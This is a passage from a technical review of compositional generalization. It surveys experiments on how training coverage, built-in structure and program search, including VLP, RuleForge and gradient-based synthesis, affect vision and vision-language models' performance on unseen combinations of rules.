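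This is a severe test because the training images never showed an F or Z piece in a pair. The networks had to handle a known part in a new position, which is at the strong end of Hadley's scale of systematicity. They also had only 4,000 training images. The result shows that small networks fail with almost no coverage, but it doesn't show how they would perform with more coverage.

### Fifty times as many examples

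In *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues (2022) measured how many examples a network needs to learn a rule. Their benchmark, CVR, has 9 elementary rules about properties such as size, shape and number, and 94 rules that combine them. Each problem shows four images, and the learner has to find the one that breaks the rule, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

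People scored 78.7% on a sample of 45 rules with 20 problems per rule. On the same rules and with the same number of problems, a ResNet-50 that had already trained on a million unlabelled CVR images scored 45.7%. It needed 1,000 problems per rule, 50 times as many as people, to reach 78.3%. That difference doesn't measure reuse alone, since people also came to the task with a lifetime of visual experience. With 10,000 problems per rule, the network reached 93.1% on the whole benchmark, so it could learn most of the rules given enough problems.

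A more direct test of reuse compares training one network on all the rules with training a separate network for each. If the rules share parts, learning them together should help. The table gives accuracy with 1,000 problems per rule.

| Network | Separate network per rule | One network for all rules |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.8 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on CVR images | 67.7 | 79.2 |
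| Vision transformer | 35.1 | 31.4 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on CVR images | 65.5 | 60.7 |

Joint training on all the rules helped ResNet-50 but hurt the transformer. Part of ResNet-50's gain may come from better perception, because joint training gives a network 103 times as many problems. However, joint training still improved ResNet-50 by 11.5 points when the network had already been pretrained on the images.

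Zerroug and colleagues also found that learning the elementary rules first helped most networks learn the combinations, but networks that had mastered a combined rule did worse on the elementary rules it contains. A learner that had solved "same size and same shape" by checking size and shape separately should have been able to do either check alone.

### More images or more combinations

Neither benchmark varied the share of combinations used in training. Uselis and colleagues varied it with a grid of two properties, such as ten digits in ten colours. If each digit appears in four colours, the network trains on 40 of the 100 pairs and is tested on the other 60. It has to name the digit and the colour separately.

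A ResNet-50 was trained on two properties with three values each, and saw each value paired with two of the other property's three values. It was almost perfect on the six pairs it had seen, but its accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on the three unseen pairs. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by no more than 17%.

Four times as many images of the same pairs made little difference, and accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. But each value in this experiment had only one partner. If every 3 is red and nothing else is, a network can identify the digit from its colour, and more images of red 3s will never reveal the mistake. More images also didn't help in a smaller experiment with photographs of real objects, which is better evidence because each value had two partners.

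Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. Trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits, ResNet-50 named the properties of unseen pairs with 66.0% accuracy when training covered 40% of the pairs and 95.1% when it covered 80%, even though the higher coverage meant half as many images of each training pair. A vision transformer improved similarly, from 71.0% to 94.5%.

Uselis and colleagues describe three stages, which they identified partly by examining the networks' internal codes:

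| Share of pairs in training | Internal codes | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | A simple classifier cannot reliably read the properties from them | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | The properties are readable, but their contributions do not simply add up | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | The code for a pair is close to the sum of a code for each property | Above 90% on most datasets |

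These figures are somewhat high because the researchers used test scores to choose the best point in training. High coverage does not guarantee generalization either. When the training set showed each irregular shape in 13 of the 14 colours, ResNet-50 scored 80.1% and the transformer 66.0%. With twice as many images, the transformer scored 57.3%.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that generalizing from a partial set of combinations requires codes of the third kind, in which the directions that represent colour are also at right angles to those that represent shape.

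The share of pairs seen in training also doesn't fully explain accuracy. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they added more values but kept the number of partners per value the same, which lowers the share. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect in a robot that learned commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. After training on a third of the possible commands, the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the new ones when there were 180 possible commands and 29% when there were 48. The larger vocabulary also gave each word more partners, because a third of 180 is 60 commands and a third of 48 is 16.

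Studies from 2026 found the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) kept the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many combinations they covered. Covering more combinations helped the models draw unseen colour–shape pairs more than adding images of each combination did. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) varied the number of withheld combinations and the size of the training set. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more were withheld, especially for spatial relations, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 images brought only limited gains. The paper also points out that earlier successes with diffusion models involved single objects whose properties varied continuously, which happened to give dense coverage.

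Models with good perception still need training coverage. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, a model that received an ideal representation of the scene was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when training covered fewer combinations.

### When separate contributions fill in a missing pair

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what one simple kind of learner does with a pair it has never seen. Their learner, a kernel model, has fixed internal features and trains only the weights that turn those features into an answer. Its answer for a new object *x* is a weighted sum of the object's similarities to the training objects *xᵢ*:

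f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ)

Training sets the weights *a*. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two objects depends only on how many parts they share. For objects with a colour and a shape, the similarity is s₀ if they share neither, s₁ if they share one and s₂ if they share both.

Suppose the training set contains no orange triangle. Then no training object shares both parts with one, and the sum becomes

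f(orange triangle) = s₀ × (sum of all weights) + (s₁ − s₀) × (sum of the weights of orange objects) + (s₁ − s₀) × (sum of the weights of triangles)

For a new pair such as "orange triangle", the model's output is a constant plus a contribution from "orange" and a contribution from "triangle". For a pair that occurs in training, the formula has one more term, specific to that pair. This term lets the model memorise any answer for the pairs it has seen, and so fit any training set, but on new pairs it can only add the separate contributions to the constant.

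The following grid shows when adding is enough. An object is positive if its colour is warm and its shape angular, or if its colour is cold and its shape round. The question marks are the pairs missing from training.

| | Square | Triangle | Circle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes | no | no |
| Orange | yes | ? | no | ? |
| Blue | no | no | yes | yes |
| Green | no | ? | yes | ? |

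In the twelve known answers, orange behaves like red and green like blue, while triangles behave like squares and ellipses like circles. So the orange triangle and the green ellipse should be positive, and the other two unseen combinations should be negative.

No sum of separate contributions can produce those four answers. Adding the scores for the orange triangle and the green ellipse counts the contributions of orange, green, triangle and ellipse once each, and so does adding the scores for the orange ellipse and the green triangle. The two totals are therefore equal, but under the rule, the first must be positive and the second negative.

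Adding does work for a different task on the same grid, where warm colours and angular shapes count +1 each, cold colours and round shapes count −1 each, and the answer is the total. The table compares the correct answers with those of a kernel model trained on the twelve known pairs. For the rule, +1 means positive and −1 means negative.

| Missing pair | Total, correct | Total, model | Rule, correct | Rule, model |
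|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange triangle | 2 | 1.6 | +1 | 0 |
| Orange ellipse | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Green triangle | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Green ellipse | −2 | −1.6 | +1 | 0 |

On the rule, the model gives all four pairs a score of zero, which amounts to a guess. On the totals it gets the pattern right but underestimates the size, because it has partly memorised the training pairs instead of relying entirely on the separate contributions. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. For grids like this one, they prove that the model multiplies every correct total by

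m = p × S / (1 + (p − 2) × S)

where *p* is the number of partners with which each value in a missing pair appeared in training, and *S* is the share of the model's internal code that represents each single property. The table uses S = 0.4, which leaves 20% of the code for exact pairs. With two partners, as here, m is 0.8. With four it is 0.89 and with eight 0.94, so wider coverage reduces the leak.

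The pairs in training must also connect all the values. Suppose that red and orange appeared only with squares and triangles, and blue and green only with circles and ellipses. Each value would still have two partners, but the training data would not determine the answer for a red circle. Adding 5 to the contributions of red and orange and subtracting 5 from those of squares and triangles would change that answer by 5 while leaving every training answer the same. Uselis and colleagues' result that two partners per value are enough relies on an arrangement that links all the values in a ring.

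Deep networks can change their internal features during training, so the proof doesn't apply to them. But Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar behaviour when they trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers on pairs of photographs. The networks underestimated totals for new pairs, but less so when training covered more pairs.

In another task, a context signal told the network which of two images should decide the answer. When training left out every combination of one kind, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on the missing combinations. When training left out fewer combinations, the context alone predicted only nine sixteenths of the answers in one version, and the networks did better than chance. Wider coverage helped here by making the shortcut of answering from the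 context alone less accurate during training.

### The case that networks need no built-in programs

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the best experimental case that networks can learn reusable parts through training. They used plain fully connected networks, the design that did worst on ConceptWorld's mixed rows. Their main tasks are mathematical functions rather than images. Each module is a grid of weights, and each task adds a few of these grids in given proportions to form one layer of a small network. The learner receives input numbers and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the small network's output.

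With 16 modules and up to three per task, the learner's R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) across six ways of describing the task. One of these gave the learner only worked examples, much as a support set does, and R² was 0.97. Larger networks generalized better, even though they also had more capacity to memorize.

As the number of possible tasks grew, the networks needed more training tasks but a smaller share of the total. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a plain network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many neurons. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

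The successful networks also appear to have formed separate parts. A linear readout could identify which modules a task used from their internal activity, and networks with more accurate readouts generalized better. Networks that failed to generalize had lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules.

These results depended on which combinations the training tasks contained. Generalization was worse when the training tasks left groups of modules unconnected or when a few modules were rare, but not when a few modules were especially common.

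If this carries over to vision, explicit programs are unnecessary wherever training data are plentiful and varied. Networks would also have the advantage that nobody has to choose their parts beforehand. Pix2Code needed handwritten functions to count well, and no one has a short definition of how "wet" looks on both a cat and a street. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that compositional generalization doesn't require stronger built-in structure, but concede that architecture affects how much data a network needs, since transformers required fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

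### What coverage costs

Supporters of built-in structure reply that it can replace training coverage that would be expensive or impossible to collect. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, tested this with networks that draw two overlapping shapes from a list of their positions, sizes and colours. One model used a single network to draw the whole picture. The other drew each shape separately, then used a built-in step to lay one over the other. Both had about the same number of adjustable weights and trained on 100,000 images. The table gives R² over all combinations of the two shapes.

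| Combinations in training | Single network | Separate drawing of each shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole range | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| One shape varies while the other stays nearly fixed | −0.500 | 0.951 |

The built-in step hardly mattered when training coverage was good, but it determined the result when coverage was poor. In that case, the single network did worse than it would have by always drawing the average image.

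Building the correct step into a network reduces the training coverage it needs but does not remove that need. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that such a network will generalize perfectly if it fits the training data perfectly and the data meet certain conditions. Every version of each shape must appear in training, and the overlaps must vary enough to reveal every part of the shape behind. When the two shapes were always so close together that part of the rear one stayed hidden, R² fell to 0.589.

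As the number of properties grows, how quickly the number of required training combinations rises depends on the kind of coverage a network needs. The table counts combinations for properties with eight values each. The third column applies the 75% level at which the networks of Uselis and colleagues became reliable, although they tested only two properties. The fourth gives the size of the smallest set in which every pair of values from different properties occurs at least once. The last gives the minimum if the contributions add up.

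| Properties | All combinations | 75% of them | Every pair of values | Contributions that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 48 | 64 | 15 |
| 3 | 512 | 384 | 64 | 22 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 3,072 | 64 | 29 |

If networks always needed 75%, training sets would soon become impractically large. The experiments of Redhardt and colleagues suggest they don't, and *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) supports the much smaller requirement in the fourth column. In that study, robots followed instructions made up of several subtasks. Small training sets led to poor results on new instructions even when they included every subtask, but sets that covered every pair of subtasks could produce strong results. When demonstrations were limited, concentrating them on a well-chosen set of instructions worked better than spreading them over all possible ones.

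Choosing such a set requires knowing the parts in advance, as designing a DSL does. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying parts of real data are mostly unknown, so nobody can yet say which training sets would be sufficient. Ordinary photo collections are also far from balanced, and in their experiments the problems came from rare parts.

Rules raise a further difficulty because they have no fixed number of slots. Colours and shapes form a finite list of pairs to cover, but a rule can always take another condition or level of nesting. The coverage experiments test new combinations, but none longer than those in training, so their results are relevant to ConceptWorld's swapped pieces but not to its rows of seven squares.

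## Programs combined with pretrained vision-language models

Pix2Code needs an object extractor for each kind of picture, and people must decide beforehand which properties it reports. A vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes images and text and produces text, can describe almost any picture without further training. Several groups have therefore combined such models with programs. Some have the model describe the pictures and use a search to find the program, while others train the model to write the program itself, and this difference greatly affects how the systems handle new combinations.

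### A vocabulary for each task

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* describes a system, VLP, that learns a rule from a few labelled images, as Pix2Code does, but uses a vision-language model in place of the extractor. The model first looks over all the images in a task and lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, up to ten of each. For pictures of birthday parties, the list might include "birthday cake", "candles", "colourful" and "blow". The model then describes each image separately, using only words from the list. One picture might become

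`[[birthday cake], [candles, colourful]]`

A small DSL works on these descriptions. It has handwritten functions such as `exists_object`, which "and", "or" and "not" can join, and for some datasets it can also count. These functions and the task's words form a grammar that gives every possible program a probability. Most choices in the grammar are equally likely, but each word has its own weight:

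weight of a word = (share of positive images that contain it) × (share of the images containing it that are positive)

Suppose "birthday cake" appears in all six positive images and two negative ones, while "balloon" appears in three positive images and no negative ones. The weight of "birthday cake" is 1 × 6/8 = 0.75, and the weight of "balloon" is 3/6 × 1 = 0.5. In practice, this weighting made little difference compared with equal weights, changing the models' average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

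Finally, a search tries programs for ten seconds and keeps the one that labels the most support images correctly. If several programs tie, it keeps the most probable one. For the birthday pictures, the result might be

`exists_object(birthday cake) and exists_object(candles)`

Unlike Pix2Code, VLP accepts an imperfect program if it finds nothing better, which helps when the vision-language model has misdescribed an image. VLP does no training and stores nothing between tasks, so it has no learned library and reuses only the handwritten functions.

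### Accuracy with and without the search

The experiments used five datasets. Three follow the format of the Bongard problems, puzzles from 1970 in which the solver sees six pictures of one kind and six of another and must find the rule that separates them. Bongard-HOI has photographs of people using objects ("carry surfboard"), Bongard-OpenWorld has freely worded concepts ("lighthouse by sea"), and Bongard-RWR illustrates abstract ideas from the original puzzles with photographs ("round objects"). COCOLogic has logical rules about photographs, such as "a dog or a car, but not both". CLEVR-Hans3 has rules about computer-drawn scenes, such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere".

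Each vision-language model also did the tasks alone, writing a rule in words and then using it to judge every query image. In a third condition, the model received the descriptions that VLP uses but had to find the rule itself. The table gives class-balanced accuracy for InternVL3-8B, the model that gained most, and the average across all five models.

| Dataset | InternVL3-8B alone | InternVL3-8B with VLP | Five models alone | Five models, descriptions but no search | Five models with VLP |
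|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | 60.5 | 77.7 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 72.9 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 59.2 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | 47.2 | 53.9 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| COCOLogic | 71.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 77.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 48.3 | 74.4 | 48.5 | 50.9 | 75.2 |
| Mean | 57.4 | 70.9 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 68.6 |

VLP raised InternVL3-8B's average from 57.4% to 70.9%, and the five-model average by 8.4 points. Nearly two thirds of the five-model gain came from CLEVR-Hans3, which has only three tasks with 20 query images each. On the other four datasets, the gain averaged 3.9 points.

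The gain came from the search rather than the descriptions. Models given the descriptions without the search averaged 57.4%, slightly less than they scored from the images. (One of them, Qwen3-VL, failed to finish its answer in over 60% of cases, but leaving it out changes the averages little.) On CURI, by contrast, most of Pix2Code's advantage disappeared once the neural network also received object lists. This may be because that network had been trained to judge scenes from labelled examples, whereas these general-purpose models had to put a rule into words first.

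In five of the 25 pairings of model and dataset, VLP did worse than the model alone. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Kimi-VL on COCOLogic, where about 13% of its descriptions were malformed. Two Qwen models lost 2.2 and 3.3 points on Bongard-OpenWorld, which contains labelling mistakes. In the task "tomato dishes", for example, one of the negative pictures shows a tomato dish. A loosely worded rule can still work despite such a mistake, but a search for the program that best fits the labels may find one that fits the mistake too. On Bongard-RWR, all versions scored close to chance, and the models often left the relevant concept off their word lists, so the search couldn't use it.

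More examples help the search choose between programs. For "carry surfboard", VLP with InternVL3-8B at first found "someone is holding or walking", which doesn't mention a surfboard. With 100 images, it found "someone is walking with a surfboard or holding one". Across three datasets, accuracy with VLP rose as the number of images grew from 20 to 100, while the accuracy of the models alone stayed flat or fell.

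People can also repair the vocabulary, as they did with Pix2Code's counting functions. InternVL3 rarely mentioned size in its descriptions, even when "small" and "large" were on its list. The researchers added functions that ask the model directly whether an object is small or large compared with the others, and accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 reached 96%.

None of these five datasets tests held-out combinations. VLP has no training phase from which to withhold them, and nobody knows which combinations were in the vision-language models' pretraining data. The results show that a search finds logical rules more reliably than direct prompting does, but not how well either method works on combinations known to be new.

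### Comparison with reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* compared three of them with VLP on the two datasets with the most complex rules. The table gives each system's accuracy in per cent and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it used.

| System | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
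|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, reasoning | 52.2 | 106,446 | 30.0 | 46,941 |
| Kimi-VL with VLP | 68.3 | 43,958 | 83.3 | 6,584 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning | 81.8 | 108,346 | 46.7 | 106,922 |
| Qwen3-VL with VLP | 78.8 | 22,341 | 68.3 | 5,052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 78.5 | 115,813 | 65.0 | 98,046 |
| GPT-5 with VLP | 81.8 | 17,404 | 68.3 | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, some reasoning and VLP | 84.3 | 183,387 | 70.0 | 84,642 |

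The search helped the weaker models much more than GPT-5. On CLEVR-Hans3, GPT-5 scored 3.3 points higher with VLP than with reasoning, which amounts to two of the 60 query images in a single run. VLP's main benefit for GPT-5 was that it used fewer tokens, about 15% as many on COCOLogic and 8% as many on CLEVR-Hans3.

### A benchmark with 24 unseen combinations

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tests vision-language models on combinations of rules withheld from training. Its benchmark, Bongard-Forge100k, has 62 basic rules about drawings of simple shapes, such as "there are more outlined than filled objects" and "the largest object contains the smallest". The 86,000 training problems use 57 of these rules and 40 combinations. One test has 19,297 new problems with familiar rules, and the other has 3,500 problems built from 24 combinations absent from the training problems.

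Each problem has six positive and six negative pictures. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the negatives include pictures that meet only one of them, so neither condition alone separates the two groups. These pictures serve the same purpose as CURI's hard negatives.

In three tasks, the models choose the correct rule from a list, state the rule in their own words, and write a program that draws new scenes. For the third task, the model receives the rule in words, without pictures. The program must draw six scenes that obey the rule and six that break it. Its score is the share of the 12 scenes that are correct, averaged over five runs. A program that doesn't run scores zero.

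RuleForge, the training method, has three stages. A model first learns to choose, state and check rules. It then also learns from 24,000 example programs. Finally, it writes six programs for each rule, and reinforcement learning favours those that produce correct scenes. The table shows results for UniLIP, a small vision-language model, along with Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on the benchmark. All figures are percentages.

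| Model | Choosing, familiar | Choosing, unseen | Stating, familiar | Stating, unseen | Program, familiar | Program, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP before training | 64.1 | 37.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0 |
| UniLIP after rule training | 82.1 | 69.5 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| UniLIP after example programs | 85.0 | 66.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 |
| UniLIP after reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 66.0 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 71.0 | 38.4 |
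| Qwen3-VL before training | 42.3 | 62.5 | 17.6 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL after all stages | 87.3 | 58.7 | 38.3 | 1.7 | 61.2 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 68.8 | 84.1 | 21.3 | 5.3 | 85.4 | 83.4 |

After training, UniLIP chose the right rule 85.0% of the time for familiar rules and 66.0% for unseen combinations. GPT-6-Sol did better on the unseen combinations than on the familiar rules, so the gap doesn't mean that unseen combinations are harder to recognise. Training doubled Qwen3-VL's accuracy on familiar rules but lowered it by nearly four points on unseen combinations, so the model evidently learned the training rules without getting better at combining them.

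Choosing from a list is much easier than stating a rule, because the list already contains the finished combination. GPT-6-Sol recognised 84.1% of the unseen combinations but stated only 5.3%. The low scores for stating rules are imprecise, however, because a small language model graded the answers and disagreed with people on 6% of a sample of 400. It also compared each answer with the reference rule, so it may have rejected other rules that fit all twelve pictures.

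### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning raised UniLIP's program score on unseen combinations from 23.3% to 38.4%, measured on only 24 programs, one for each combination. Eight of the programs ran before this stage and 13 ran after it. Those that ran got about 70% of their scenes right before and 71% after, so nearly all the improvement came from more programs running. A program that breaks the rule in all 12 scenes would still score 50%, because it gets the six negative scenes right, so 71% is only 21 points above that baseline.

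The improvement would mean little if the model had been trained on the test combinations. Reinforcement learning used 16,000 prompts covering 163 combinations, about four times as many combinations as the picture problems contain. Xu and colleagues state that the exact test combinations never occur in training, but readers can't check this because the paper doesn't list the 163 training combinations.

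Even without any overlap, practice on so many combinations could explain much of the gain. The example programs in the previous stage covered the 62 basic rules, so this was probably the model's first extensive practice at writing programs for combinations. Ordinary networks also did better on unseen combinations when their training covered more combinations.

GPT-6-Sol wrote programs that ran for 22 of the 24 combinations, and it scored almost the same on the combinations as on the single rules. It had the full documentation for the drawing functions, while the trained models had only short instructions, so the comparison with UniLIP is uneven. The result still shows that a strong general model can write programs for these combinations without training on the benchmark. GPT-6-Sol's difficulty was finding the rule from the pictures.

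UniLIP had the same difficulty. On 1,000 problems with unseen combinations, Xu and colleagues had it state the rule from the pictures and then write a program for the rule it had stated. Only 21.2% of the scenes were correct, compared with 50.1% when they gave it the correct rule.

### Learning to write longer programs

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied what kind of training enables a language model to combine functions. Each of their tasks shows three coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the change. The model receives the grids as arrays of numbers, so the tasks don't test vision. The programming language has 119 functions for operations such as rotating a grid or replacing a colour. The number of steps in a program is how many levels deep its functions are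 nested. The main model, Qwen3-8B, could not write such programs before training.

Some two-step programs do the same thing as a one-step program. For example, flipping a grid from left to right and then from top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand banned 85 pairs of functions that reduce to something simpler. They also ran each remaining program on a set of varied grids and discarded it if a shorter program gave the same outputs. This comparison covered all 587 one-step programs and tens of thousands of longer ones. When they checked 500 of the two-step programs used for training, only two still had a one-step equivalent.

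The example grids can also make one of the two steps unnecessary. If all three are symmetrical, "flip, then recolour" gives the same result as "recolour". Ma and Anand therefore chose examples that rule out as many one-step programs as possible.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 450 one-step tasks and 100 two-step tasks, then tested on 500 new two-step tasks. The table gives the percentage that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

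| Two-step training programs | Examples chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps needed | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| One step would do | 0.6 | 0.1 |

(The 18.3% leaves out one of seven training runs, which failed to converge. With that run included, the average is 16.4%.)

When trained only on one-step tasks, the model scored 0%, so learning the functions did not enable it to combine them. Two-step tasks with shortcuts hardly helped, because the model could fit them without combining functions. With 250 two-step tasks without shortcuts, the score rose to 33.6%.

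Reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to combine functions either. It makes the model more likely to write programs that work, but the model has to find one by chance first. A model trained only on one-step tasks never got above 1% on two-step tasks with reinforcement learning. For a model already trained on two-step tasks, reinforcement learning added 2.1 points with 64 attempts per task but made no detectable difference with 512. It had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. This fits the RuleForge results, where UniLIP could write some working programs for combinations before reinforcement learning began.

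The model needed training examples for each additional step. After training on 250 two-step tasks, it solved only 2.2% of three-step tasks. Adding 250 three-step tasks to the original mixture raised its score on four-step tasks from 0.9% to 2.3%, and adding 500 did no better.

The models in these experiments were fairly small and could not write the language beforehand. Ma and Anand note that other studies did find that reinforcement learning improved composition, and they suggest that pretraining had already taught the models in those studies the relevant skills.

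### Functions learned one at a time

The system in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* also learned its functions only in isolation, but it scored 91% on new compositions when it used gradient search.

The functions are more than 20 operations on sequences of numbers, such as reversing the sequence, moving it three places left or adding 2 to every number. Each training task uses one operation, and each test task uses two or more. One network reads example inputs and outputs and writes a program as a short series of codes from a vocabulary of 512. A second network, the interpreter, carries out the codes one at a time.

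After each code, the interpreter converts its result back into the form of an ordinary sequence, so every operation receives the kind of input it had in training, whichever operation came before it. The tensor modules tested on CLOSURE were not restricted in this way, and their outputs seemed to work only with modules they had been combined with in training. When *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* removed either the step-by-step interpreter or the separate codes, average accuracy over three tests of new programs fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

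The interpreter alone was not enough, because the network that generates the programs had only produced them for single operations. Sampling more programs from that network helped only slightly. The gradient search instead starts from 8,192 varied guesses and adjusts each one 100 times to reduce its error on the examples. This is a lot of computation for a small problem, since 20 operations give only 400 two-step programs and 160,000 four-step ones. A system that already had the operations could try them all.

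The grid programs are also harder to express. One example from Ma and Anand rotates a grid and then stretches it by a factor equal to the original grid's width:

`hupscale(rot90(grid), width(grid))`

This program has two branches, one for the rotated grid and one for the width. The interpreter can only run one series of codes and can't pass a variable number to an operation. Its 91% result therefore doesn't show that a gradient search would solve the grid tasks.

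### Why writing a program is not enough

A programming language guarantees that a valid program will run correctly on any combination of its functions. It doesn't guarantee that a network will write the right program. The reason lies in how the network assigns probabilities. In a grammar like VLP's, the probability of a combination depends only on its parts. In simplified form,

P(cake and candles) = P(and) × P(cake) × P(candles)

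A network that writes a program word by word uses everything it has written so far:

P(cake and candles) = P(and) × P(cake | and) × P(candles | and, cake)

If "cake" and "candles" never appeared together in training, the last factor can be tiny even though both words are common. NS-VQA's generator had this problem on CLOSURE, where it almost never produced the right program for a new use of "and". Sampling more programs doesn't help much in such cases. If the right program has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the network has a 0.6% chance of producing it in 64 attempts and a 5% chance in 512.

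In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured this weakness in transformers that write arithmetic formulas. They generated every formula with up to six operators, so they knew exactly how each test formula differed from the training set. Performance fell by more than 30% when the correct formula had a structure outside the range covered in training. More varied training data raised accuracy on other unfamiliar tests from about 10% to 19%. More computation also helped, but each equal gain required multiplying the amount used.

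VLP's grammar-guided search covers only the words on the model's list and the programs it can reach in ten seconds. Within those limits, it can find a new combination as easily as a familiar one with the same probability under the grammar.

### Recent general-purpose models

Vision-language models have improved quickly at tasks of this kind. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four other models on Bongard-HOI and on problems about relations between drawn shapes. All five did much worse than people, and no better than guessing on problems with more than five objects.

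*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) uses programs to check the rules a model proposes for the original Bongard problems. The model proposes 12 rules for each puzzle and writes Python programs that apply each rule to the images. Some programs contain a threshold, such as how stretched a shape must be to count as elongated, and a separate procedure fits it to the examples. If no program labels at least 90% of the examples correctly, the model classifies the images directly.

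With this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 of 99 puzzles, up from 44 without it, and GPT-4o solved 31, up from 24. People solve about 47 on average. When Claude received the correct rule and only had to apply it, programs were more accurate than direct judgement on spatial puzzles (79.2% against 74.4%) but less accurate on puzzles about number (75.6% against 87.8%). Langenfeld and colleagues suggest that programs do worse on number puzzles because many of them require dividing each image into its own set of parts, which can be hard to express in a program.

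Checking rules isn't always enough. In one failed puzzle, the rule was "there is a triangle on the concave side of an arc". The models had done about as well as people, or better, on earlier puzzles about triangles and about concave shapes. But the model never proposed the combination, so the programs had no correct rule to check.

Newer models can write and run code while solving a task. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tested three such coding agents on 100 visual reasoning tasks, including completing symmetrical patterns, rotating objects and solving matrix puzzles. Codex had a mean score of 0.923, Claude Code 0.894 and Gemini CLI 0.893. These tasks don't require finding a concept that separates positive from negative scenes, which is where GPT-6-Sol had the most trouble. The scores are therefore better evidence that current models can carry out visual rules in code than that they can discover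 new combinations of those rules.
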